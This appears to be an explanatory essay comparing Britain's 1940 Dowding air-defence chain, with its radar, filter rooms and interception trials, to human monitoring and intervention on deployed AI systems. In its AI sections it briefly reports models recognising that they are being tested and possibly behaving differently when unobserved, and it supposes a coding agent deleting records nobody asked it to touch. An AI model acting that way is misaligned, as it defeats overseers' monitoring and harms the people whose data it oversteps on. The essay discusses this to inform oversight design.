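# Chain Home and the Dowding System as a Precedent for Human Oversight of AI

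## The comparison and the ideas it needs

The Dowding system was the air defence network that Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) used to fight the Battle of Britain in the summer and autumn of 1940. It was named after Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, the part of the RAF that defended the country against bombers. Telephone lines connected a chain of coastal radar stations called Chain Home, the volunteer aircraft-spotters of the Observer Corps, and a series of rooms where officers decided which fighters should meet which raid. People interpreted the information and made the decisions along the way. The system is therefore a possible precedent for how people can supervise AI systems that work faster than they do.

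Britain's defenders had little time to respond to a raid in 1940. In *The Battle of Britain*, an official despatch written in 1941, Dowding (1946) put the average effective range of a Chain Home station at about 80 miles. A bomber flying at 240 miles an hour, slightly below the top speed he gave for the main German types, would cover that distance in 20 minutes.

The sensors were also limited. Chain Home could not detect aircraft below 1,000 feet. Smaller stations filled this gap, but they reached only about 30 miles and could not measure height accurately. The radar faced out to sea, so only the Observer Corps could follow a raid once it had crossed the coast, and its members had to work by sound at night or when cloud hid the aircraft. Radar estimates of the number of aircraft in a raid were sometimes wrong by 300 or 400 per cent.

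Britain had too few fighters to patrol everywhere. When war broke out, the Air Staff estimated that 52 squadrons were needed, and Dowding counted the equivalent of 34. By July 1940 he had 59, but many had come back worn down from the fighting in France and others were still training. The solution was to keep fighters on the ground as far as possible until somebody knew where to send them.

Any chain of this kind has four functions. Sensing gathers reports, filtering turns them into a usable picture, deciding selects a response, and acting carries it out. In 1940, when a radar station detected aircraft, its operators telephoned in a position, called a plot. Staff in the filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters merged conflicting plots into tracks, one for each formation, and separated British aircraft from German ones. Dowding thought this separation was the hardest and most important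 part of their work. Commanders at two lower levels, the Group and the Sector, then chose the force to send. Pilots took off, and a controller guided them by radio until they could see the enemy.

The Dowding System also had to track the RAF's own fighters. The Association of RAF Fighter Control Officers writes in *Understanding The Dowding System* that a commander in battle needs an accurate picture of events, knowledge of where his own forces are, and a way to send orders and get reports back. To locate the fighters, ground stations took bearings on a radio signal that selected aircraft transmitted for 15 seconds of every minute.

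### Nodes, loops and minutes

A node is a point in the chain where a person or machine interprets information or makes a decision. The filter room was a node, but the telephone line that carried its tracks to the Groups was not, because it only passed information on.

The time budget is the number of minutes between detection and the last moment at which a response can still work, and all the nodes have to share it. If the defenders wanted to meet the raid detected 80 miles out before it reached the coast, they had 20 minutes. A squadron at "Readiness" could take off in 5 minutes, which left 15 for plotting, filtering, two levels of decision and the climb. A squadron at "Available" had 20 minutes' notice and would have missed the raid. Putting pilots on "stand-by", at 2 minutes' notice, saved 3 more minutes but tired them. Public air raid warnings had a similar time budget. Police and fire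 stations got a preliminary caution when raiders were 20 minutes' flying time away, and the sirens sounded about 5 minutes later if the threat remained.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens, as when a clerk releases a payment that a bank's software has prepared. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as a driver does with cruise control. The two phrases cover many different arrangements. Siewert, Wetherall and colleagues (2025) sort human involvement into three grades using computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a procedure can solve. They treat the person as an "oracle", an outside source of answers.

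- In trivial monitoring the machine always reaches a result unaided (a total function), and the person looks on.
- In a single endpoint action the machine converts the case into one question, and the person's answer is the result. The mathematical counterpart is a many-one reduction: a computable function *f* such that *x* belongs to set *A* exactly when *f*(*x*) belongs to set *B*, so that one answer about *B* settles the matter.
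- In close interaction (a Turing reduction) the machine can ask any number of questions, each depending on the answers so far.

An approval button usually belongs to the single-question grade, where the quality of the decision depends heavily on how the machine has framed the question. The 1940 chain relied instead on repeated exchanges. For example, filter room staff could ask a radar station for a fresh position on a numbered track.

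Being on the loop is the weaker safeguard if events move quickly. Leins, in *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”*, doubts that a person in that position will be able to pause, question and stop an active system as Stanislav Petrov could. In 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false. A person on the loop may have the right to intervene but too little time to do so.

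A false alarm is an alert when nothing is wrong, and a miss is a failure to alert when something is. If the filter room mistook returning British bombers for a raid, sirens sounded and fighters took off unnecessarily. If a German formation came in below 1,000 feet and no station reported it, that was a miss. Waiting for more plots before declaring a raid hostile reduces false alarms, but it takes minutes and makes late warnings more likely. Misses are much harder to count than false alarms. Aircrew who found a friendly bomber knew that the alarm was false, but Dowding could say only that whole formations might have gone unrecorded on days of heavy fighting.

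### Watching and stopping a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system is an AI model in use outside training, including agents, which are models that act on real software and websites. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers to map how organisations monitor such systems. It defines monitoring broadly, as any measurement once a system is in at least partial working use, and divides it into six categories: whether the system still does its job, whether the service stays up, how well it serves its users, whether it is secure, whether it complies with rules, and how it affects people on a large scale. Testing before release cannot replace monitoring, because the same input can produce different outputs and a laboratory leaves out most of what real users do.

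Measurement can't stop anything by itself, because it supplies only two of the four functions, sensing and some of the filtering. Intervention has to supply the rest. A log records the AI system's inputs, outputs and actions. A monitor, which is a program and often an AI model, reads the log and raises alerts. Triage then discards false alarms and ranks the remaining alerts so that the serious ones reach someone with the authority to act.

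| Function | Dowding system | Deployed AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Radar stations and observers report positions | Logs record inputs, outputs and actions |
| Filtering | The filter room turns plots into tracks and separates friend from enemy | Monitors raise alerts; triage sorts them |
| Deciding | Group and Sector commanders choose the force | Someone with authority chooses whether and how to intervene |
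| Acting | Fighters take off and intercept | Blocking, rollback or shutdown |

The possible responses have different deadlines. Blocking means refusing an action before it takes effect, which may leave only a fraction of a second to respond. Rollback means restoring an earlier state of the data or an earlier version of the model. It can happen after the event, but it only works on things that someone can undo. An engineer can restore a deleted file from a backup, for example, but cannot recall a message that a stranger has read. Shutdown stops the system but does not repair damage already done. An organisation's claim that it "can intervene" is therefore vague unless it specifies the response and the time that response needs.

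Air traffic control offers a working example of such a chain around an AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a case in which oversight tools compare the AI's predictions with the real movements of aircraft on radar and warn of possible collisions. Dashboards show supervisors the load in each block of airspace, and the supervisors merge or split blocks in response. The tools relieve people of some scanning, but someone now has to work out why an alert went off and whether it is genuine.

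### AI in the fighter's place, AI in the raider's place

An AI system can stand in either of two positions in this picture, and arguments from 1940 change their meaning with the position.

When AI takes the fighter's place, it carries out the response under human command. For example, a security agent disconnects an infected computer when an analyst orders it to. The threat is something other than the AI, and the design questions are who may give orders, how exact the orders need to be, and whether anyone can recall the AI once it has started.

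If AI takes the raider's place in the comparison, people are watching the AI, and the questions are about detection, especially what the sensors miss. Rao and colleagues point to cases in which models recognised that they were being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use. German crews exploited a gap in coverage in a cruder way, by flying under the radar.

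An AI system can be both an ally and a threat. A coding agent can repair a fault as instructed and, in the same session, delete records that nobody asked it to touch. The same is true of AI monitors. The trade outlet SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a layered arrangement in which AI systems watch other AI systems and pass serious risks up to people. Each monitor is part of the defence, but it is also a model whose failures somebody has to catch. In 1940, by contrast, every aircraft belonged to one side or the other, although a plotter might mistake a British formation for a German one. During that year, British aircraft began to carry a device that marked their radar echoes as friendly. A similar device would not resolve the doubt about an AI agent, because people already know where the agent came from but not what it will do next.

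In *The ‘human exception’ in AI governance*, Hardoon (2026) complains that nearly every framework treats AI agents as the main source of risk and people as the wise observers. He wants both held to the same standards. The 1940 record partly supports him, since the people in that chain introduced errors as well as guarding against them. According to Dowding, even pilots who had met a large formation were often guessing at its size.

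### Who has drawn the comparison

Military writers have made the comparison with AI on the defenders' side. Cyber and Specialist Operations Command's *80 years on from the Battle of Britain* (2020), a blog post by the British body then called Strategic Command, presents the principles of the Dowding system as still valid: gather information from every source and get it quickly to those who decide. In the post, AI, machine learning and cloud computing take the place of Chain Home as the technology that gives an advantage in understanding information and passing on orders. AI therefore collects, filters and relays information, but does not take the fighters' role. A reader, David Stubbs, commented that success had also depended on leaders who understood the delays that filtering caused and who delegated to people they trusted.

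In Air & Space Forces Magazine, Douglas Birkey of the Mitchell Institute, an American air-power research centre, likens the RAF's network to the US Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System, a planned web of sensors and data links with AI support. Birkey regards automatic data-sharing between machines as the natural next step after 1940, but he thinks technology is not yet trustworthy enough to make decisions. He was judging the technology of around 2021, so this view could become outdated.

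The Association of RAF Fighter Control Officers calls command and control human functions that depend on technology. Its paper does not discuss AI, and the statement works more as a definition than as a finding, so new technology could not disprove it. Wing Commander Ben Sharp's distinction between command and control is more useful here. In *Next generation command and control*, he defines command as a person's authority to direct forces, and control as the exercise of that authority to carry out the commander's orders. By these definitions, a machine could take over much of the control while a person kept command, a possibility that the phrase "human functions" obscures. Sharp thinks that command and control in the air arguably matured with the Dowding system, but he mentions AI only in passing.

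A brief search of preprints, news, the web and discussion forums found no work that applies the Dowding system to AI governance, meaning the rules and institutions for supervising AI, though such work may exist. The version of the comparison that matters most for governance, in which AI takes the raider's place, seems to have had little or no discussion.

### When a precedent counts as evidence

There is little direct evidence about human oversight of AI, which makes it tempting to look to older cases. The European Union's AI Act reflects the belief that human oversight makes AI governable. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, a 2025 critique of oversight policy, objects that this belief is asserted without evidence or clear requirements. A historical precedent could help fill the gap if it does more than resemble AI oversight.

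The fullest study of this kind of reasoning, Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the analogy say that the two fields differ too much because AI is general-purpose software, largely in private hands, and hard to detect. Hatz replies that copying a policy requires close similarity, but much of the analogy's value does not. An old case can supply concepts, show what is unlikely to work, or make a radical proposal discussable. Finding out why a successful policy would fail in the new setting is also useful. Hatz repeats warnings from the reviewed works that history provides no direct counterfactual and that a single case is a sample of one.

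Both warnings apply to 1940. Anyone who cites a feature of the Dowding System as proof that the feature works must first show that it contributed to the victory, and the victory alone does not show that. Dowding gave great weight to the Cabinet's decision to send no more fighter reinforcements to France except to cover the final evacuation, and to the surge in aircraft production under Lord Beaverbrook. He also noted that a British pilot who came down over England could be fighting again the same day. Any of these might have made a mediocre control system look good.

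The new case must then share the conditions that allowed the feature to work. The sensors must detect what matters, each node needs enough time for its task, and the response must still be effective when the order arrives. Merging conflicting reports before they reach a decision-maker helps wherever there are many reports and few decision-makers, whether the reports are radar plots or software alerts, so evidence from 1940 has some bearing on it. That evidence gives much weaker support to the claim that people should take the decisions because people took them in 1940. No machine of the time could have replaced the commanders, so the battle never compared the two. The Dowding System also had 20 minutes to divide among its nodes, so it offers no precedent for a node that needs a minute to think when an agent completes a harmful action in one second.

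## Plotting tables, radar and the first interception trials, 1917–1937

The Dowding system's command rooms were older than its radar. They date from the summer of 1917, when German Gotha bombers attacked London in daylight and a raid on 13 June killed 162 people. The War Cabinet appointed a committee of the Prime Minister, David Lloyd George, and the South African general Jan Smuts. Eight days later they recommended putting the fighters and the anti-aircraft guns under one commander. Alexander's *‘Despised and Neglected’?* says that principle still applies in air defence.

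The post went to Major General Edward Ashmore, an artilleryman and pilot. His command, the London Air Defence Area, was formed on 8 August 1917. He placed a belt of guns 25 miles east of the city with a zone for fighters behind it, and he improved the telephone lines between ground observers and his operations room.

### Ashmore's map table

The operations room, at Horse Guards in central London, contained a large map table. When an observer reported aircraft, staff put a wooden block on the map at the reported position. Others watched the table and telephoned the positions to 25 regional control rooms, where staff copied their own part of the map and alerted the guns, searchlights and airfields in their area.

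A marker on a map showed where a raid had been when someone saw it, but the raid kept moving. To show how old each marker was, plotters used a clock with its face divided into five-minute segments of red, yellow and blue. They gave each new marker the colour under the minute hand. When the hand was over red, a red marker was less than five minutes old and a marker in the previous colour was less than ten. A bomber flying at 240 miles an hour covered 20 miles in the five minutes between colour changes. The colours repeated every 15 minutes, so plotters had to clear old markers before they could be mistaken for new ones. Histories disagree on whether the clock came into use during the First World War or in the 1920s.

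Jordan writes in *The Air Defence of Great Britain* that a report could reach the London Air Defence Area within a minute and that fighters could be in the air five minutes later.

The effect of central control is harder to judge. The defenders turned back two daylight raids in August 1917, after which the Germans switched to night attacks, and on 19 May 1918 guns and fighters shot down six Gothas. But Ashmore also had better aircraft and more guns than his predecessors. Basil Collier, in the official history's chapter *Retrenchment and Air Defence*, wrote that fully centralised control came in only after the German raids had ended. Without it, the defences had brought down about one in twenty of the raiders that came within reach.

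Most of this organisation disappeared after the war, and by the end of 1920 London had no guns or searchlights. Planners began to rebuild it in 1922 and 1923, with France as the notional enemy because it had the only large bomber force in range. They put the fighters' zone 35 miles inland. A bomber flying at 120 miles an hour would take 17½ minutes to cover that distance, and fighters waiting on the ground needed that long to take off and climb to the bombers' expected height of 14,000 feet. This left towns nearer the coast with only guns or no defences at all.

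In 1924 a committee that included Ashmore recommended a network of observer posts covering the country south of a line from the Bristol Channel to the Humber. This became the Observer Corps. Its posts reported to 18 centres, which had direct lines to the headquarters of a new command, Air Defence of Great Britain. Posts close to a fighter sector could also call that sector directly. The Poverty Bay Herald's *To Defend London* (1926), reporting a lecture by Ashmore, put the posts in the eastern counties six or eight miles apart. Six years before radar was first demonstrated in Britain, the Evening Post's *Central Control* (1929) described to New Zealand readers a "wonder map" in an underground room, from which a hidden staff would control searchlights, guns and aeroplanes.

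### The exercises of 1927 to 1935

The RAF tested the network in mock raids, with better results than politicians' statements suggested. Stanley Baldwin, soon to be Prime Minister again, told the country in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through", which Alexander considers disingenuous given the figures the RAF already had. It would have been fair to say that some bombers would always get through. Ashmore took a similar view in a 1929 book, summarised in the press report *London's Air Defence*. He argued that no defence could keep raiders away from London, but that heavy enough losses would make the attacks die out.

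| Exercise | Intercepted by day | Intercepted by night |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | Half of all raids, day and night together | |
| 1928 | 48 of 57 raids | No figure |
| 1931 | 83 per cent of raids | 46 per cent of raids |
| July 1934, closing phase | 7 of 9 squadrons | 29 of 40 attacks |
| July 1935, one night and morning | 7 of 8 squadrons at dawn | 11 of 30 raids |

Reports from the time give a more mixed picture of the July 1934 exercises than a common account in which most of the bombers reached London unseen, even after controllers had learned their positions. About 350 aircraft took part, with some 180 bombers flying against a similar number of fighters. According to the press report *Metropolis Raided*, the Observer Corps picked up the first formations and eight fighter squadrons went up to meet them. Even so, three squadrons with 36 bombers reached the Air Ministry building without interception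 an hour after the start. The Air Ministry's explanation, printed in *War in the Air*, was that the communications had been overloaded and had not run smoothly, and that the bomber crews had approached their targets skilfully. The weak point therefore lay at least partly in the communications between the observers and the fighters.

The defenders did better as the week went on. The Otago Daily Times' *Attacks on London* (1934) gave the closing figures in the table and an official estimate that the raiders would have lost a third of their number on one night. The same official report acknowledged that a real enemy would choose misty nights. Fog had already grounded the fighters once, while raiders were "bombing" Marble Arch, according to the Northern Advocate's *Air Raid Experiments* (1934). Umpires also could not measure what would happen after an interception, because nobody fired. A year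 later, the night score had dropped to 11 raids in 30, according to *Bombers Caught by Defenders*, which suggests how much such results depended on the weather and the bombers' tactics.

Even when observers tracked raids successfully, fighters had little time to intercept them. On one night in 1934 the Observer Corps followed two bomber squadrons for more than 100 miles, but *Aerial Defence*, a press verdict on the exercises, still predicted that the RAF would move some fighter units inland from the south coast to give them longer to intercept. Bombers were getting faster, and every such move left more of the country undefended. The alternative was to detect raids while they were still over the sea.

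### From listening to radar

The only instruments available for detecting approaching aircraft were acoustic. Along the coast the RAF had built sound mirrors, concave concrete walls up to 200 feet long that concentrated engine noise for a listener or a microphone. In 1934 their operators located every raid that approached the areas they covered, but the distance varied widely, and sometimes the bombers were almost overhead. The range could be as short as five miles even in good conditions.

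The underlying problem was that sound is slow, and better mirrors could not have fixed that. If a detector has range *r*, the bomber flies at speed *v* and sound travels at speed *c*, the warning time is *r*/*v* − *r*/*c*, the bomber's flying time minus the time its noise takes to arrive. Sound travels at about 760 miles an hour. At a range of five miles, a bomber doing 80 miles an hour, roughly the speed of a Gotha, gives 225 − 24 = 201 seconds of warning. A bomber doing 240 gives 75 − 24 = 51 seconds. The Hawker Fury, the fastest-climbing British fighter of the early 1930s, needed about seven and a half minutes to reach 20,000 feet.

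Late in 1934 the Air Ministry set up a scientific committee on air defence under the chemist Henry Tizard, who had been a pilot in the First World War. It first met on 28 January 1935. One question before it was whether a radio "death ray" could stop an engine or kill a pilot, as was repeatedly claimed. The radio expert Robert Watson-Watt had passed the question to his assistant, Arnold Wilkins, whose calculations showed that such a ray would need far more energy than any transmitter could supply. Wilkins then remembered a Post Office report that passing aircraft made radio reception fade. If an aircraft disturbed radio waves enough for engineers to notice, a receiver might be able to detect it.

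Watson-Watt proposed sending out short radio pulses and timing their echoes. The distance to an aircraft is the speed of the wave multiplied by half the time the echo takes to return. An echo from 60 miles away returns in about 0.0006 seconds, which practically eliminates the delay that had severely limited the sound mirrors. Bournemouth University's *The Daventry Demonstration* recounts that officials immediately proposed a grant of £10,000, provided a demonstration succeeded first. Dowding, then the Air Ministry's head of supply and research, had insisted on a practical test.

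The test on 26 February 1935, near Daventry in the English Midlands, was simpler than the proposal. A Heyford bomber flew near the BBC's short-wave transmitter while the scientists watched a receiver. Its display showed signals reflected from the aircraft interfering with those coming straight from the transmitter. This proved that radio could detect an aircraft, but it gave no distance or position. By that summer the pulse method was detecting bomber-sized aircraft at 60 miles, and the Air Ministry was planning the coastal stations that became Chain Home.

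According to Alexander, Tizard visited the headquarters of Air Defence of Great Britain in October 1934 to discuss "electrical" methods of warning, and his committee considered Watson-Watt's paper there five days before the Daventry test. These dates are evidence against the account, often given by historians, that outsiders rescued the RAF. The officers at the headquarters already had the rooms, telephone lines and procedures, and they knew what they lacked.

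### The trials at Biggin Hill

Tizard saw that locating a bomber by radar would be of little use unless somebody could guide a fighter to the right place at the right height and time. Planners expected radar to give about 15 minutes' warning. On 13 July 1936 Tizard asked the Air Ministry for flying trials to find out how long an interception would take if the ground staff learned a bomber's approximate position when it was ten minutes from the coast.

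The fullest account is Campbell's *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’*. Campbell is the daughter of Sholto Douglas, the Air Ministry officer who arranged the trials, and wants to restore his share of the credit, but she works from the correspondence and minutes. Douglas and the commander of No. 11 Group chose the fighter station at Biggin Hill in Kent. The station's commander, Wing Commander Eustace Grenfell, ran the trials with Tizard, helped by a navigation specialist, Squadron Leader Robert Ragg, and a scientist, B. G. Dickins. Dowding, who had just taken over Fighter Command, complained that he had heard too little about the plans. *The prototype CH system*, from Bournemouth University, describes strong resistance from senior officers. Campbell's documents show friction over who was in charge, but also that the Air Ministry was willing to provide aircraft and let the trials run as long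 as necessary.

Flying began on 5 August 1936, with Gloster Gauntlet biplanes as the fighters. Campbell reports that slow Westland Wallace biplanes were playing the bombers early in 1937, and that in April Tizard remarked that regular interceptions of foreign airliners would be valuable practice but politically undesirable. This evidence complicates the usual list of targets, which runs from imaginary aircraft through civil airliners to Blenheim bombers.

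The bombers' flights gradually became harder to predict. At first they flew straight along an agreed course, from a known starting point and at an agreed height. Later their crews were allowed to turn when they liked, then to change height as well, and finally to change speed. Each turn forced the navigators in the operations room to work out a new course for the fighters. Meanwhile, the fighters flew towards the wrong place, and some interceptions failed.

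The first calculations used trigonometry and mechanical calculators. Somebody soon suggested an automatic device that would calculate a course and a meeting time from the wind and the speeds and positions of both sides. The RAF officers preferred a practised eye and dead reckoning (estimating a position from speed, heading and time flown). Grenfell lost patience with what he called the "confounded machines" and directed a perfect interception by eye. The calculators of 1936 took too long for a problem that changed whenever the bomber turned, so his success does not show that people are better than machines at the task in general.

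Tizard warned in September that errors in dead reckoning grew with the length of the chase and with each change of course. If a fighter's speed is wrong by ten miles an hour, its calculated position is off by two miles after 12 minutes. He therefore wanted to use radio direction-finding to check where the fighters were.

### The equal-angles method

Tizard himself contributed a rule that a controller could apply in seconds. The controller drew a line on the map between the fighter and the bomber, measured the angle between this line and the bomber's course, and sent the fighter off at the same angle from the other end, on the same side of the line. The line and the two courses formed an isosceles triangle, and the aircraft met at its tip. Airmen called the method the "Tizzy Angle".

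Suppose the two aircraft are 40 miles apart and the bomber's course makes an angle of 60 degrees with the line between them. The fighter also flies at 60 degrees to that line, which makes the triangle equilateral, so each aircraft is 40 miles from the point where their courses meet. At 240 miles an hour, the bomber takes 10 minutes to get there. A fighter flying at 300 takes 8, which leaves it two minutes to gain height or turn into position.

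In general, each aircraft flies *d*/(2 cos *θ*), where *d* is the distance between them and *θ* is the angle. The controller does not need to know either speed, provided the fighter is at least as fast as the bomber. If the bomber turns, the controller draws a new line and repeats the procedure. The method works badly when the bomber flies nearly at right angles to the line. At 80 degrees the two aircraft in the example would have to fly 115 miles each, and at 90 their courses would never meet.

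With the same speeds and starting positions, a fighter on an exactly calculated course, about 44 degrees from the line, would have met the bomber after 7.1 minutes instead of 10. But the approximate rule suited the time available, because a navigator who spent three minutes finding the exact course would have lost the whole advantage, and the course would have been out of date by then.

With the new method, interception rates reportedly rose above 90 per cent by the end of 1936 when the bombers' height was known and steady. They were about 60 per cent when the bombers changed height or the fighters arrived below them. The triangle is flat, so it doesn't account for height. A fighter that reaches the meeting point 5,000 feet too low needs about two minutes to climb, while a bomber at 240 miles an hour flies another eight miles.

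Campbell's figures support the first rate. On straight, pre-arranged courses the fighters intercepted in 26 of 28 runs, or 93 per cent. She gives no equivalent for the 60 per cent. Her later figure is higher than that. By April 1937, in 17 of 20 runs, or 85 per cent, the ground staff had brought fighters within three miles of a bomber that was changing height, speed and course. The 60 and 85 per cent figures measure different things, since a fighter three miles away may still be too low to attack or may lose the bomber in cloud. Twenty runs is also a very small sample, and this result is statistically compatible with an underlying rate anywhere between about 64 and 95 per cent.

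None of these runs used radar; the minutes of a meeting on 21 April 1937 record that none had been available for the trials up to that point. The organisers gave the ground staff the kind of information they hoped radar would provide, and tested whether people could act on it in time. They could therefore discover that the calculators were too slow, and that controllers needed to locate their own fighters, before the chain was built around different assumptions. Pilots also gained confidence from learning that the ground staff knew roughly where they were and could bring them home in bad weather. A company that runs AI agents could rehearse a shutdown in the same way, with invented alerts, before it has a monitor it trusts.

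This approach meant that the trials began with the hardest problem already solved, because the bomber's starting point was known. Success at Biggin Hill therefore could not show how controllers would cope with doubtful echoes and wrong positions. Most runs also involved only one target. Work on several simultaneous interceptions continued in early 1937, but the slow Wallaces held it back, and the exercises did not begin to address how to tell British bombers from hostile ones until later that year. German and French broadcasting stations deliberately jammed the radio at every exercise, and avoiding certain frequencies was only a partial remedy. Having the Post Office or the Admiralty supply organised jamming for the trials was still only a proposal. Night flying remained a side issue. No one had to choose which of several raids to leave alone, or to send tired pilots up for a fourth time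 in a day.

The RAF added radar to the trials later in 1937. The second Chain Home station, at Dover, had opened by July and a third, in Essex, by August, according to DeGering's *Radar Contact*. That autumn the RAF repeated the Biggin Hill experiments with the five stations that then existed, and was very pleased with the results. But the extra stations created a new problem, because two of them could report the same aircraft in different places.

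## Turning radar reports into tracks, 1937–1939

When two radar stations placed the same aircraft in different positions, a controller could not tell whether one raid was coming or two. Each new station made such disagreements more common, and in August 1937 the Air Ministry ordered twenty more. By the outbreak of war there were about 19 on the east coast and six on the south, according to *Radar Personalities*, an online collection of articles about radar's developers. They covered the sea from the north of Scotland to Portsmouth.

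Dowding put the average spacing of the stations at about 30 miles. Their range was usually 80 miles, and close to 200 in the best conditions. At the usual range, a formation 60 miles off a straight coast would be within reach of three or four stations, and each would report its own estimate of the position.

### What a Chain Home station measured

A typical east-coast station sent out radio pulses from aerials on steel towers 110 metres high. An operator watched a line of light that ran from left to right across a screen. The outgoing pulse showed at the left end and the echo from an aircraft further along. The operator read the aircraft's range from a scale that went up to 200 miles, as the RAF Museum's *RADAR* describes.

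Bearing was harder to measure because a Chain Home station sent its pulses over a wide arc instead of sweeping a narrow beam across the sky. The operator had to work out the direction from the returning echo. Two sets of receiving aerials, at right angles to each other, picked up the echo at different strengths depending on its direction. The operator turned the pointer of a goniometer, a device that combined the two signals, until the echo on the screen shrank to nothing. The pointer then showed the bearing.

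Scanlan describes an awkward side effect of this method in *Chain Home Radar*, a personal reminiscence. While the pointer rested on one bearing, the station could not detect anything on that bearing. The operators' first rule was therefore to keep the pointer swinging across the whole arc of about 100 degrees. The same person had to update the existing tracks and watch for new echoes, which first showed as a tiny break in the noise on the screen.

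The goniometer also gave the same reading for an aircraft due east as for one due west. Before taking a bearing, the operator switched in an extra aerial to check that the echo came from in front of the station, a step called "sensing". An electronic block was also supposed to suppress signals from behind.

To find height, the operator used the goniometer to compare the signals from aerials at two levels on the tower. The ratio of the signals gave the angle of elevation *φ*, and the height was roughly *r* sin *φ*, where *r* is the range. In trials at Bawdsey in April 1937, the measured heights were within 2,000 feet of the true figure. At a range of 60 miles, an error of 2,000 feet corresponds to only a third of a degree. The method worked only at elevations of at least about 2.5 degrees, so a bomber at 15,000 feet had to come within about 60 miles before a station could measure its height.

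The length of the radar pulse made it hard to count aircraft. Each pulse lasted 20 microseconds, so it was about six kilometres long. Two aircraft returned overlapping echoes if their distances from the station differed by less than half that length, or about two miles. The operator then had to guess the size of a formation from the appearance of one merged echo, which helps to explain the errors of 300 or 400 per cent. Dowding defended the stations on this point because they had not been designed to count large formations.

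### Fixing a position from two ranges

An operator could read range directly from a scale, but had to judge when the echo disappeared to get a bearing. When two stations detected the same aircraft, it could therefore be better to ignore both bearings and use only the ranges, a method called a range cut. A circle around each station, with the measured range as its radius, passes through every place the aircraft could be. The two circles cross once at sea and once inland, and the crossing at sea gives the position.

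Suppose two stations are 30 miles apart and an aircraft is 60 miles out, opposite the midpoint between them. It is then about 62 miles from each. If the stations are *d* miles apart and report ranges *r*₁ and *r*₂, the aircraft's distance along the coast from the midpoint is

*x* = (*r*₁² − *r*₂²) / 2*d*

With correct ranges, *x* is zero. If one station's range is a mile too long, *x* becomes (62.8² − 61.8²)/60, or about 2 miles, while the distance from the coast changes by only half a mile. A five-degree error in the bearing from one station would move the position by about 5 miles. To match the range cut, that station would need a bearing accurate to within about two degrees.

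These errors are illustrative. *The Chain Home radar system*, a 1985 article in the GEC Journal of Research, says only that plot quality varied considerably with the aircraft's range and bearing from each station.

A range cut became less accurate further out, because the circles crossed at a shallower angle. At 120 miles, the same one-mile error would move the position about 4 miles sideways. Range cuts could also give false positions when there were several formations. With two formations, each station reported two ranges, and the circles could cross at four places over the sea, only two of which contained aircraft. With three formations there could be nine crossings. Even a poor bearing helped to rule out the false ones, and so did the next set of plots, because a false crossing was unlikely to move as an aircraft would.

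### Low fliers and aircraft over land

The smaller stations that covered the gap below 1,000 feet were called Chain Home Low. According to Thomas's history of the site, *RAF Bawdsey, Bawdsey, Suffolk* (1995), they grew out of Army research at Bawdsey into detecting ships, and the RAF began to use them in July 1939. They swept a narrow beam, about 1.5 degrees wide, which made them extremely accurate in direction. But a bomber flying at 240 miles an hour would cross their 30-mile range in seven and a half minutes, and a squadron at "Readiness" needed five of those minutes to take off.

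Dowding, who had to rely on the Chain Home Low stations in battle, wrote that they could not give heights with any accuracy. Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections* states that they gave accurate altitude information down to 500 feet, but that figure is more likely the lowest altitude at which they could reliably detect an aircraft. They also missed aircraft flying just above the waves.

Over land, the Observer Corps had the opposite weakness. Its members could see low aircraft well in clear weather but often could not see high formations. Sound was a poor substitute because the noise of an aircraft at 20,000 feet takes about 18 seconds to reach a listener directly below, and in that time a bomber at 240 miles an hour flies more than a mile.

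The filter room dealt with radar reports. The observers' reports bypassed it and went first to the Corps' own centres, which had plotting tables, and from there to the Sector and Group operations rooms. The Groups then passed the tracks up to Fighter Command.

### When the filter room began

The first attempt to report radar positions was meant to work without people relaying them. For the air exercises of September 1936, the scientists at Bawdsey planned to send positions by telephone line to a device at Fighter Command, which would show each aircraft as a bright spot on a map on a screen. One of the Bawdsey radar operators recalls in *Radar Personalities* that the device was so unreliable that they soon gave it up and telephoned the results instead. The radar also performed badly at first. At a demonstration for Dowding, Tizard and the Air Minister, the transmitter was short of power, so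 the first weak echoes appeared only when everyone could already hear the aircraft.

In 1937 Watson-Watt set up a group at Bawdsey to work on reporting. Thomas dates the first filter room to August of that year, when staff began comparing Bawdsey's plots with those from two newly opened stations. The historian Derek Wood explains why filtering was needed in a talk printed in *The Battle Re-Thought* (Probert and Cox, 1991). He says tracks went off in all directions until the map looked like a spider's web, and somebody had to join up those that belonged together and remove those that were obviously false. Dowding gave much of the credit for the detailed procedures to R. G. Hart, who had set up the radar training school at Bawdsey in January 1937.

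The Bawdsey filter room was already two years old by the exercises of August 1939, so filtering cannot have begun after them. Another common account says Dowding introduced the filter room after those exercises, as an improvement at his headquarters, Bentley Priory. The later date may refer to some change in the headquarters room.

The order of events matters for the comparison with AI because the filter room's staff had two years to practise before the war, while the number of stations was still growing. The room was set up to deal with a problem that appeared as soon as a few sensors overlapped. Five stations took part in the August 1938 exercises, and on Good Friday 1939, with fifteen available, the chain began a 24-hour watch.

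### From an echo to a track

The work went through six steps.

1. The radar operator called out the range and bearing of an echo, and the height if possible. The station's staff plotted the position on a board and read off a grid reference of one letter and four digits, which identified a square one kilometre across.
2. A teller, the person who read out positions by telephone, passed this reference to the filter room.
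3. A plotter in the filter room put a counter on the corresponding square of a large map. The counter showed which station had sent the plot and when.
4. A filterer compared the counters, decided which ones came from the same formation, and placed an arrow to show its position and direction.
5. The formation received a track number. It began with X for unknown, and staff changed this to H for hostile or F for friendly once they had identified it.
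6. Another teller read the track over direct telephone lines to the operations rooms, where plotters reproduced it on their own tables.

The line carried requests from the filter room as well as reports from the radar station. Scanlan recalls that filter room staff might ask for a fresh position or the height of a hostile track, or say that a neighbouring station had a plot about 120 miles away and ask whether the operator could find it. An operator with too many echoes to follow therefore knew which one the staff needed next.

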